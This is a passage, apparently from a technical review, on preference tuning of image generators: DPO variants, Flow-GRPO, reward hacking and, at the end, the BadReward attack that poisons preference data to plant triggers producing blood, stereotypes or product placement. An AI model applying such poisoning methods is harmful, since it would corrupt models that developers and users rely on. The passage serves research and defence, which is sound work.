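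Other variants keep the fixed pairs and change how the noise is chosen. *InPO* (2025) works backwards from a finished picture to the noise the model might have generated it from, so that tuning concentrates on the parts of the process that matter most for that picture. In Xu, Li and colleagues' tests on SDXL, InPO scored slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO on HPS v2 (0.304 against 0.301) but lower on GenEval (58.3% against 59.2%).

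### One choice, many differences

Two images for the same prompt usually differ in lighting, pose, background and number of objects at once. The preference label doesn't show which difference decided the choice, so the model learns a little from all of them.

Cheng Xian and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the picture and changing the caption. A language model rewrites a correct caption so that it no longer fits the picture, for example by changing "three trees" to "five trees" or "inside" to "outside". The image model then learns to denoise the picture better with the correct caption than with the altered one. These pairs need no human judges and don't go out of date when a new model appears. But they can't teach the model which pictures people find more attractive, because each pair contains only one picture. The method beat the ordinary versions of Diffusion-DPO and its binary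 counterpart on Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, Cheng Xian and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a large set of good pictures with captions, which may explain part of the gain.

ToPO (token-oriented preference optimisation) uses ordinary pairs and tries to identify which parts of the pictures matter. The frozen copy of the model denoises both pictures at four noise levels, with the same noise added to each. The places and noise levels where its errors on the two pictures differ most get more weight in the loss, because the pictures presumably differ there in a way that matters to the model. Cross-attention then links places to words. For a robot with the number 42 on its chest, the area around the digits gains weight, and background texture that no word describes loses weight. The human label still determines which picture the model should move towards.

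On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO scored 0.81 on ImageReward, against 0.25 for the published Diffusion-DPO model. This comparison favors ToPO because its training started from the model that had already learned to imitate the winning images, which scored 0.64. Each method gained about 0.17 over its starting point.

The paper's controls are more informative. The GenEval average was 47.1% with uniform weights, 50.9% with ToPO's weights, and 49.3% with ToPO's weights shuffled at random. More than half of the gain therefore remained when the weights were unrelated to the pictures' content. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise. ToPO also finds only where two pictures differ, not why someone chose one of them, and better weights can't fix that. If the person picked the robot for its background, moving the weight to the digits trains the model on the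 wrong part of the picture.

### Single judgements and whole lists

Diffusion-KTO, published in 2024, needs only a yes or no for each picture instead of a choice between two. This suits products that collect a thumbs up or down, since users rarely rate two pictures for the same prompt. Its loss raises the implicit reward of an acceptable picture above a baseline and lowers that of an unacceptable one below it. The baseline estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the original. In Xu, Li and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-KTO scored 0.62 on ImageReward, well above Diffusion-DPO but about the same as training the model to imitate the preferred pictures. Its advantage over Diffusion-DPO may therefore come more from the good pictures in Pick-a-Pic than from the yes-or-no format.

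Wang and colleagues instead use every picture that Pick-a-Pic has for a prompt. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, scores the pictures with PickScore, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and subtracts the average share from each. If three pictures have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. The best picture should become more likely, the worst less likely, and the middle one should hardly change. If the pictures were compared in pairs, the middle one would count as a clear loser against the best and a clear winner against the worst.

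The loss also penalises large changes, so each picture's implicit reward has a finite target, and the loss stops pushing the reward once it gets there. The best picture's target is positive, so the model can't do well on this loss by getting worse at every picture, as it can with Diffusion-DPO. The drawback is that the method needs a reward model again and inherits PickScore's biases.

Using the full ranking of each list added little. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the complete method raised ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.81 on a standard set of prompts, while a version trained only on which picture in each list was best reached 0.78. Diffusion-DPO scored 0.35, so most of the improvement over it must come from something else, perhaps the different loss or the use of PickScore's labels instead of individual people's choices.

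### What the variants add to prompt following

Wang and colleagues also used GenEval to compare models based on SDXL. They tested their own model and took the other models' results from another paper that used the same scripts. The table gives the results as percentages. "Two colours" means that two objects must each have the right colour.

| Model | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Position | Two colours |
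|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 55.1 | 71.0 | 42.8 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 57.2 | 80.6 | 45.6 | 11.0 | 20.8 |
| Step-by-step variant | 55.4 | 80.1 | 38.4 | 11.8 | 20.5 |
| Diffusion LAIR | 59.2 | 82.6 | 39.7 | 13.5 | 28.3 |

Preference tuning mainly made SDXL more likely to draw both objects that a prompt names. It did little for their positions, perhaps because people seldom choose a picture based on where objects are placed. Diffusion-DPO improved counting slightly, but both variants made it worse, including Diffusion LAIR, which has the best overall score. The step-by-step method was meant to improve aesthetics, so its low score here doesn't show that it failed at its aim.

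ToPO's best result was on position, where it scored 16.8% against 10.8% for Diffusion-DPO in the same paper. Its overall score was 61.7%, but that paper measured untuned SDXL at 57.8%, compared with 55.1% in another measurement. This 2.7-point difference for the same model is larger than the lead of either ToPO or Diffusion LAIR over Diffusion-DPO, so the results don't establish which variant is better.

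The preference scores need similar caution. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplies the training pairs for most of these methods, so a model can raise its PickScore just by fitting the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users.

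## Flow-GRPO, reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Diffusion-DPO trains on existing pairs of pictures. In reinforcement learning, the image model generates new pictures during training, a program scores them, and the weights change so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. The score can come from a reward model such as PickScore or from a simple check, such as whether an object detector finds three birds. Because the pictures always come from the current model, the training data doesn't go out of date. But over thousands of rounds, the model can drift towards pictures that score well but look bad.

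*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought reinforcement learning to flow-matching models. In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers that followed, covering images, video, speech and other media.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

To make a picture more or less likely, reinforcement learning needs the probability of the model's own output. Nobody can compute that exactly for a whole picture from a diffusion model. DDPO, which Black, Janner and colleagues published in 2023, gets around the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision:

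- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture.
- The policy is the probability that the model gives to each possible next picture.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished picture.

In the original diffusion method, each step adds a little noise, so the next picture follows a bell curve around the network's prediction. This makes the probability of a single step easy to calculate. If 50 steps lead to a high-scoring picture, DDPO changes the weights to make each of those steps more probable. The score is a single number given at the end, so any program can supply it.

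DDPO sets no limit on how far the model may move from the original. In *PRDP* (2024), 250 epochs of DDPO on 45 animal names, with an aesthetic predictor as the reward, led to similar images for every prompt. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so ignoring the animal didn't lower the reward. DPOK, another method from 2023, penalizes divergence from the original model. In the experiments of *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024), DDPO reached the highest average reward but moved far from the data distribution, while DPOK stayed close to it with a somewhat lower reward.

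Direct reward backpropagation treats the image model and the scorer as one long calculation and traces the score back through both to find how each weight should change to raise it. ImageReward's training method did this for a single late step, and DRaFT, also from 2023, applied the idea to HPS v2 and PickScore. The scorer has to respond smoothly to small changes in the picture, so a rule that counts birds won't work. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers suspected this approach of making a scorer's flaws easier to exploit, because training follows the scorer's gradients directly. They also note that models trained with DRaFT sometimes lost diversity and developed visual patterns specific to the reward.

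### Adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

A flow-matching model has no randomness after the starting noise. Each noisy picture leads to exactly one next picture, so there are no alternatives to compare and no bell curve from which to read a probability. Flow-GRPO changes the step so that it removes some extra old noise and puts fresh noise in its place. In the notation used earlier, where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (picture), the rule becomes

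next = current + Δ × velocity − Δ × σ² / (2(1 − t)) × estimated noise + σ × √Δ × fresh noise

Here Δ is the step size and σ the strength of the randomness. The first two terms are the ordinary step. Take the pixel from the first section, with noise −0.4, value 0.8 and velocity 1.2. Halfway along its path it is at 0.2, and an ordinary step of 0.1 moves it to 0.32. Liu and colleagues set σ to 0.7 there. Removing the extra old noise shifts the pixel to about 0.34, and the fresh noise then adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

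With very small steps, the noise removed and the noise added balance, and the noisy pictures have the same distribution as before at every stage. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues saw no difference between pictures made with and without the added randomness. Larger steps leave a little too much noise. In the example, the total is 0.415 instead of the scheduled 0.4. A later method, coefficients-preserving sampling, corrects the amounts because, as Liu, He and Li explain, a scorer may reward leftover noise as if it were fine texture.

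When Liu and colleagues set the overall level of random noise to 0.1, the pictures varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising it to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 gave no additional benefit. Above 1.0, the noise ruined the pictures, the reward fell to zero and training failed.

### From a group of pictures to an update

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method that DeepSeek developed for language models. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that memory by making several attempts at each prompt and comparing them with their own average. One round of Flow-GRPO works as follows:

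1. The model draws 24 pictures for one prompt, with randomness in every step.
2. The reward function scores each finished picture.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the picture's advantage.
4. Training makes the steps behind pictures with a positive advantage more probable and the steps behind those with a negative advantage less probable, up to a limit.
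5. A penalty holds the model close to a frozen copy of the original.

Suppose a group has only four pictures, with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the steps that produced the best picture more likely and those that produced the worst less likely. The two average pictures have almost no effect.

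Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a steady size whatever the scale of the reward, but it also turns a difference too small to see into a strong signal. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, mention a variant called Pref-GRPO that compares pictures in pairs to avoid such "illusory advantages". Pref-GRPO needs many more comparisons and works only with preference rewards.

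The limit in step 4 applies to the ratio between a step's new and old probabilities. If the limit is 0.2, a step with an advantage of 1.41 adds more to the objective as its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, but adds nothing further beyond 1.2. For a negative advantage, the gain stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. This prevents one lucky picture from changing the model too much. According to Liu, He and Li, GRPO-Guard found that the average ratio drifts below 1 during training, so the limit no longer restrains both directions equally. It corrects this by recentring the ratios.

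The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities. This is because both models' steps follow bell curves of the same width, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their centres.

Generating 24 pictures per prompt takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and kept the usual 40 for the finished model. The 10-step pictures had drifting colours and blurred details, but training only requires distinguishing better pictures from worse ones in the same group. Training ran more than four times as fast without losing reward. Cutting the steps to five brought no consistent improvement.

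### What Flow-GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The first uses GenEval's detector and gives partial credit for near misses, so a picture of four birds earns 0.67 for the count when the prompt asks for three. The second is for written text and falls with each wrong letter, so a sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" earns 0.75. The third is PickScore.

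Flow-GRPO raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, above the 84% listed for GPT-4o. The largest gain was in object positioning, from 24% to 99%, and counting rose from 50% to 95%. Accuracy in rendering written text rose from 59% to 92%. With the same group size, Flow-GRPO also beat training on each group's best picture and a version of DPO that paired each group's best and worst pictures. The DPO version worked better when the pairs came from a regularly updated model, which supports training on newly generated pictures.

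The same detector supplied the reward during training and scored the GenEval test, so a model can reach 95% partly by learning to draw objects in the way that detector recognises most easily. The training prompts also came from GenEval's own templates, although the team removed the test prompts.

Other tests show that much of the skill was real. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model scored 90% on 20 kinds it had not trained on, up from 64%. After training to draw two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, its score for two-dimensional positioning nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, while counting rose only from 0.593 to 0.675 and texture slipped from 0.734 to 0.724. Training on templates evidently improved how the model positions objects in general and, to a lesser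 degree, how it counts them.

### Faster successors

Flow-GRPO gives the same advantage to every step in generating a picture, so an early step that placed the birds correctly is penalized for a feather drawn badly at the end. TreeGRPO reduces this problem by branching. It continues one noisy picture in several ways and compares the results, so any difference in reward must come from the steps after the branch. Liu, He and Li report that it trains 2.4 times as fast.

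Most other successors cut the cost of drawing the pictures or of computing the step probabilities:

| Method | What it changes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| MixGRPO | Adds randomness in only a short window of steps, which moves during training | 71% less training time for its fastest version |
| DiffusionNFT | Adds noise to finished pictures and trains towards the good ones and away from the bad | 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO |
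| AWM | Uses the ordinary flow-matching loss, weighted by each picture's advantage | 24 times as fast |
| DGPO | Learns from the ranking within each group, with no step probabilities | About 20 times as fast |

*OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images generated by earlier versions of the model and corrects for their mismatch with the current version. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another shortcut, FPO, which keeps the limit on probability ratios but estimates the ratios from flow-matching losses.

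These savings are hard to compare. Liu, He and Li report that DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98, whereas the Flow-GRPO paper reports a starting score of 0.63 for the same model. The lower starting score probably comes from sampling without classifier-free guidance. If so, part of DiffusionNFT's gain only replaces what guidance would have provided.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

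Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve or gets worse. He et al. use a strict definition, under which a reward is hackable if a model can reach the highest possible score and still be worse, by the true standard, than before training.

A small error in the reward can make a model favor worse pictures. Suppose a model initially draws two pictures equally often, and the reward wrongly scores the worse one 0.1 higher. In the ideal solution given in the section on Diffusion-DPO, with β = 0.05, the worse picture becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the better one.

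Reward hacking is clear in flow-matching models. When He and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train a model on text accuracy, which checks only the letters, the model produced a storefront with the requested name but also with visual noise, artefacts and a blurred background. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 12 expert evaluators compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore raised that score from 21.70 to 22.82, but the evaluators rated image quality lower. Training on text accuracy raised it from 58% to 91%, but both quality and aesthetics got worse. The paper lists a version with the divergence penalty separately, so these results probably come from training without it.

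Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles made the most systematic comparison of rewards in 2026. They used Janus-Pro, which is an autoregressive image model, not a diffusion model, so their results are better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion.

Researchers trained the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on the preference score HPS, on an object detector, on both together, and on a vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered measures of objects and meaning, and the scores in that run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the vision-language model raised the score used as the reward but lowered preference and aesthetic scores. The scenes also became simpler, with the object in the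 middle.

Malformed objects appeared under all four reward settings. Examples included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Tests on the team's 202 pairs of sound and malformed images help explain why. HPS did little better than chance at telling them apart, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs because it still recognizes a cow with an extra leg as a cow. An aesthetic predictor scored the sound image higher only 42% of the time, so training on it could encourage malformed objects.

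The damage also depended on the model. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Every reward raised all three ratings for the small Janus-Pro, probably because it had much room to improve. For the 7-billion-parameter version, HPS lowered consistency from 0.43 to 0.42 and realism from 0.55 to 0.47. The same flawed reward may therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

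### What the divergence penalty preserves

The oldest remedy for reward hacking is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without this penalty. The table shows the task score next to three measures that were not part of the reward. DeQA rates distortion and damaged texture.

| Reward used in training | Penalty | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
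|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval's checks | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval's checks | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

When GenEval's checks were the reward, the penalty preserved nearly all the quality that training destroyed without it, and it didn't lower the task score. When PickScore was the reward, the other measures looked fine even without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. This doesn't show up in the table's scores, because each score rates one picture at a time.

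Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that some prompts still led to reward hacking. Mao and colleagues had much less success with the penalty. Flow-GRPO scored 21.84 on PickScore and 80% on text with it, compared with 22.82 and 91% without it. They used a different model, and their runs may have been too short for penalised training, which is slower.

The strength of the penalty also has to suit the model. In tests of DRaFT in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL produced good pictures with a penalty setting of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took 32 GPU-hours on H100s.

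He and colleagues object that the penalty treats every change alike. If two pictures deserve the same reward but the original model rarely drew one of them, the penalty keeps that one rare. In a toy experiment with points instead of pictures, a strong penalty prevented the model from learning, and a weak one let it collapse onto a few clusters.

GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward looks least trustworthy. To find them, it compares each picture's rank under the training reward with its average rank under an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For example, it would penalize a picture that ranks above 90% of the others on text accuracy but only 30% on the other two scores, because this is a likely case of reward hacking. GARDO also replaces the frozen copy with a more recent version of the model from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't hold back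 a model that has improved.

He and colleagues report that this reduces reward hacking without slowing training. But once the reference moves, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model, so preventing reward hacking depends more on the two extra scorers. Both are weak at recognising malformed objects, as their results on the 202 pairs show. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also adapts the penalty during training. With DiffusionNFT, this reduced the number of pictures with plain white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

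Other methods reward variety directly. DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures generated for a prompt into clusters by content and gives a bonus to those in small clusters. Liu, He and Li report that this increases diversity by 13% to 18% at the same quality. The bonus does not discourage malformed objects, and could even favour pictures that contain them if these are unusual enough to form a small cluster.

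### Combining several rewards

A second reward can make the first harder to exploit, because an object detector, for example, doesn't reward a picture just for being colourful. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the detector, both scores rose more steadily, but by less than when each reward was used alone. For the larger Janus-Pro, the combination brought consistency on WISE to 0.48, higher than either reward alone. The pictures still had oversaturated colours and malformed objects, flaws that a combined reward can't detect if all of its component rewards miss them.

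The rewards may also conflict. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and text accuracy together. Text accuracy reached 91%, as it had with that reward alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its value before training, evidently because the text reward dominated. Multi-GRPO is meant to prevent this by computing the advantages separately for each reward before adding them, so that a reward with a wider spread doesn't dominate the others. Even so, trying different weights requires another training run.

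### Detecting malformed objects

Hong and colleagues designed ArtifactReward to target the flaw that the other rewards missed. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The team labelled about 200 pictures and used a program to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. The program looked at the mistakes, proposed new instructions and kept those that best separated sound pictures from malformed ones. The final version includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate surrealism.

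On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward scored the image without artifacts higher 80% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward and 53% for HPS. The 80% figure may be too high if the pairs overlap with the images used to tune the question. ArtifactReward's effect on training is better evidence. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for the larger Janus-Pro model.

| Reward used in training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
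|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Realism rose sharply in every case, and consistency barely changed. Aesthetics fell whenever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the colours became less intense, which some users would regret and others would consider an improvement.

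The method needs few labels, but a model with 7 billion parameters has to process every training image. This model also ranks the wrong image higher in about a fifth of the pairs. Like any fixed scorer, it has flaws that longer training may exploit. These results come from an autoregressive model, so the remedy's effect on diffusion models has yet to be measured.

### Letting the reward model keep learning

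Mao and colleagues try to close such gaps by updating the reward model as the image model changes. Their method, Adv-GRPO, borrows from adversarial training, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from reference pictures. The image generator Qwen-Image made eight reference pictures for each prompt. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3 in the usual way, with PickScore as the reward. They treated it as a sign of reward hacking if the model's pictures scored higher on average than the references. Whenever this happened, the program retrained the last layers of PickScore's image network to rank the references above the new pictures.

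Adv-GRPO scored 22.78 on the original PickScore, almost the same as Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons between the two. For text in images, the reward is a rule that checks letters and can't be trained, so the team added a second reward for similarity to the reference images. Text accuracy stayed at 91%, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the new images 85.3% of the time.

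The team also replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures. A small classifier on top of it compares whole pictures and random patches with the references. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's aesthetics to the original's in 72.4% of comparisons. GenEval accuracy rose from 61% to 69% and text accuracy from 59% to 69%. No measure fell, but rewarding the tasks directly raises these two accuracies far more.

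Adversarial training requires two networks to learn at compatible rates, and the DINOv2 version updated the classifier ten times for each update of the image model. The references also determine which images are rewarded. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the model learned to draw anime. With pictures from Qwen-Image, it learns that model's tendencies, including any malformed hands. The evaluators compared the results with images from Flow-GRPO and Stable Diffusion 3, so their votes don't show whether the method can surpass its references.

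### Training on real pictures

Using real photographs avoids picking up the habits of another image generator. DDRL, which Liu, He and Li describe in their survey, adds a divergence penalty that runs in the opposite direction from Flow-GRPO's. Flow-GRPO penalises the tuned model for generating pictures that were unlikely under the original model, while DDRL penalises it for becoming unlikely to generate real pictures. In a diffusion model, DDRL's penalty roughly amounts to mixing ordinary denoising training on captioned pictures into the reward training, as the ImageReward team did in 2023.

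This keeps the model from forgetting kinds of picture that the reward undervalues, without making it keep the weaknesses of its earlier version. Liu, He and Li report that the developers tested DDRL with over a million GPU-hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations. That is far more testing than any other remedy here has had, but the survey doesn't break down the results.

The developer needs a large set of good captioned pictures and has to use some of the computation to train the model on them. The penalty also does little to discourage new kinds of mistake. If a model drew realistic pictures 90% of the time and malformed ones the other 10%, and the realistic ones were as varied as the real data, its divergence from the data would be only about 0.11. Flow-GRPO's penalty would be much larger if the original model almost never drew such malformed pictures.

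## BadReward and the poisoning of preference data

Reward models and Diffusion-DPO both learn from recorded choices, and neither can distinguish honest choices from planted ones. An attacker can therefore bias an image model by adding examples to that data, which is a form of data poisoning. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) present such an attack, BadReward, in *The Alignment Illusion*, which they describe as the first study of data poisoning in the preference tuning of text-to-image models.

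### Why preference data is exposed

Preference data is scarcer than captioned pictures, which developers can collect from the web in enormous numbers, because someone has to judge every preference pair. *DeDPO* describes this as prohibitively expensive at large scale. A few planted pairs therefore make up a larger share of the dataset. Duan and colleagues used a public dataset of about 44,900 comparisons, 2% of which is about 900 pairs. In the Pick-a-Pic data used to train SDXL, 2% would be about 17,000 pairs.

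The expense also encourages developers to reuse public datasets. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models, describes this as common practice. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) points out that the pictures in these datasets typically come straight from image models without explicit quality control. Companies that sell crowdsourced judgements do test their workers with questions that have known answers, but this only catches careless workers, not a planted pair whose label is correct.

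Preference tuning also comes late in training, so any faults it adds may remain in the finished model. Several recent image models include it, and developers rely on it to correct faults from earlier stages.

### Two attackers with different access

BadReward links a trigger, an ordinary word or phrase in a prompt, to a concept the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a poisoned model might put a strawberry in most pictures of fruit. Users who ask for fruit set off the attack without knowing it.

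Duan and colleagues consider two attackers. One controls the labels and adds complete examples to the dataset, each with a prompt, a winning picture that contains the concept and a losing picture that doesn't. This attacker doesn't need to know the internals of the image model or the reward model. But the concept is plainly visible in the winning pictures, so an inspector might notice that pictures with strawberries, for example, are repeatedly preferred.

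The other attacker can only submit prompts and pairs of pictures, and honest annotators choose the winners. The poisoned picture looks like a good picture of what the prompt describes, so the label appears correct. But the network that encodes the picture for training represents it much like a picture that contains the concept. This attacker must know the reward model's design and have a copy of the open network it is built on, such as CLIP or BLIP. Diffusion-DPO has no reward model, so attacking it requires the image model's own encoder.

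The second scenario works only if annotators choose the poisoned picture. In a blind test with 120 such pairs, each judged by three people, the poisoned picture won 91.67% of the time. In a separate check for anything suspicious, the annotators flagged 0.83% of the poisoned pictures, or one in 120. Duan and colleagues call this evidence direct but limited, because the test was small.

### What 2% of poisoned data did

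The main tests used the second kind of attacker, and poisoned pairs made up 2% of the data. The team tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each with Diffusion-DPO and with Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section. For Flow-GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the poisoned data.

They then gave each tuned model new prompts that contained the trigger but not the concept. Three vision-language models (Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) checked every picture for the concept, and the attack counted as successful if at least two found it. The table shows the percentage of pictures with the concept.

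| Trigger and concept | SDXL, unpoisoned | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, Flow-GRPO | SD 3.5, unpoisoned | SD 3.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD 3.5, Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traffic accident", blood | 3.1 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 4.7 | 40.6 | 92.6 |
| "Attractive lady", black skin | 2.3 | 87.5 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 67.6 |
| "CEO", bald | 4.8 | 53.9 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 92.2 | 64.8 |
| "Fruit", strawberry | 9.4 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 6.3 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
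| "Cat", anime style | 3.9 | 82.8 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| "Old", eyeglasses | 26.6 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 92.2 | 87.5 |

The highest success rate was 96.88%, which Diffusion-DPO reached twice. Averaged over the six goals, success rates for the four combinations of model and method ranged from 67% to 75%. These rates should be compared with those for unpoisoned models, since SDXL drew eyeglasses in about a quarter of its pictures for "old" even without poisoning.

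The goals also differ in how harmful they are. Unrequested blood may breach content limits. An unrequested strawberry is a minor failure to follow the prompt, while a model that makes most chief executives bald produces a stereotype. Only the blood goal would concern a typical safety team, but the other five show that an attacker could use the same method to favour a product or demean a group.

A developer who looked only at average scores on ordinary prompts would have no reason to suspect the attack. On 1,920 prompts without a trigger, CLIPScore and PickScore changed by at most 0.6%. The Fréchet inception distance improved slightly, probably because the reference pictures came from Flux, as did many pictures in the preference data. On trigger prompts, the distance worsened by about 20%, and the other two scores fell by 3% to 6%.

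### How a small bias becomes a common picture

The exp(reward / β) formula from the section on Diffusion-DPO shows how much a small bias in the reward can change what a model draws. Suppose poison raises the reward of pictures with blood by 0.1, and all other rewards are equal. With β = 0.02, the odds of drawing blood rise by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.02) = exp(5), or about 148. A model that drew blood in 4.7% of its accident pictures would then draw it in about 88% of them. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.05, it would draw blood in about 27%.

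Real training falls short of this ideal, so the calculation doesn't predict the results in the table. But it shows why a reward model that looks only slightly biased can still do great damage, and the measured biases were large. Training on the poisoned data raised the share of test pairs in which ImageReward gave the picture with blood the higher score from 8% to 90%. For strawberries, the share rose from 56% to 100% with a reward model built on CLIP.

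Flow-GRPO can amplify the poisoning further through the way it scales rewards. If the pictures in a group are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus for blood becomes a strong signal, provided at least one picture contains blood. Duan and colleagues used groups of four, so at a rate of 4.7%, about one group in six would contain such a picture. Each time one is rewarded, blood becomes more likely in later pictures, and the poisoned reward model gives the same bonus in every round.

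The failed attack on cats fits this account. Unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew none of its 256 test cats in anime style, so Flow-GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce and reached only 2%. Diffusion-DPO did better, at 15.6%, perhaps because it trains on the supplied pictures. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model was largely unable to draw the flat anime style of the poisoned pictures.

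### Poison from earlier stages, and how clean tuning weakened it

Most earlier research on poisoning image models targets the captioned pictures used before preference tuning. Duan and colleagues describe Nightshade, which corrupts a model's response to particular prompts, and B², which plants biases. In both, the attacker only has to get pictures into the training data. Others have poisoned the models that write captions. *BackdoorDM* (2025) also lists attacks that interfere with the training process or edit a finished model's weights, and Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, warn that third-party models may already contain a backdoor. Duan and colleagues tested Nightshade and B² on their own six goals and report that BadReward did better in 7 of 12 settings and tied in one, taking the better of Diffusion-DPO and Flow-GRPO each time. When the two methods are counted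 separately, BadReward beat the stronger earlier attack in only 8 of 24 cases and tied in one, so poisoning the preference data was not generally more effective.

Preference tuning can also defend against poisoning. In another experiment, Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 with captioned pictures so that it drew Donald Trump when a prompt asked for a joker. They then applied Flow-GRPO with an unpoisoned ImageReward, and the poison's effect faded during training. They cite similar evidence from language models. The effect probably faded because a picture of Trump matches "joker" badly, so it scores lower than the pictures of jokers that the model still produces.

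The clean tuning had favourable conditions because it used varied prompts about jokers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger might include very few prompts that contain it. The reward model also has to score the planted content lower. A bald chief executive matches the prompt as well as one with hair, and the unpoisoned CLIP-based reward model preferred the bald one in 49% of pairs, so tuning on its scores would do little to remove that bias. Clean preference tuning is therefore only a partial remedy for earlier poison, and it depends on the preference data that BadReward attacks.

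### The defences that Duan and colleagues tried

BadReward first tested two filters that check finished pictures. One of them, Q16, caught 149 of the 159 pictures with blood but also rejected 43 without blood, so it blocked 75% of all pictures. The other, the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, caught only eight of the 159. For the attack's other five goals, neither filter lowered the success rate by more than 2.73 percentage points, because neither is designed to block eyeglasses or strawberries.

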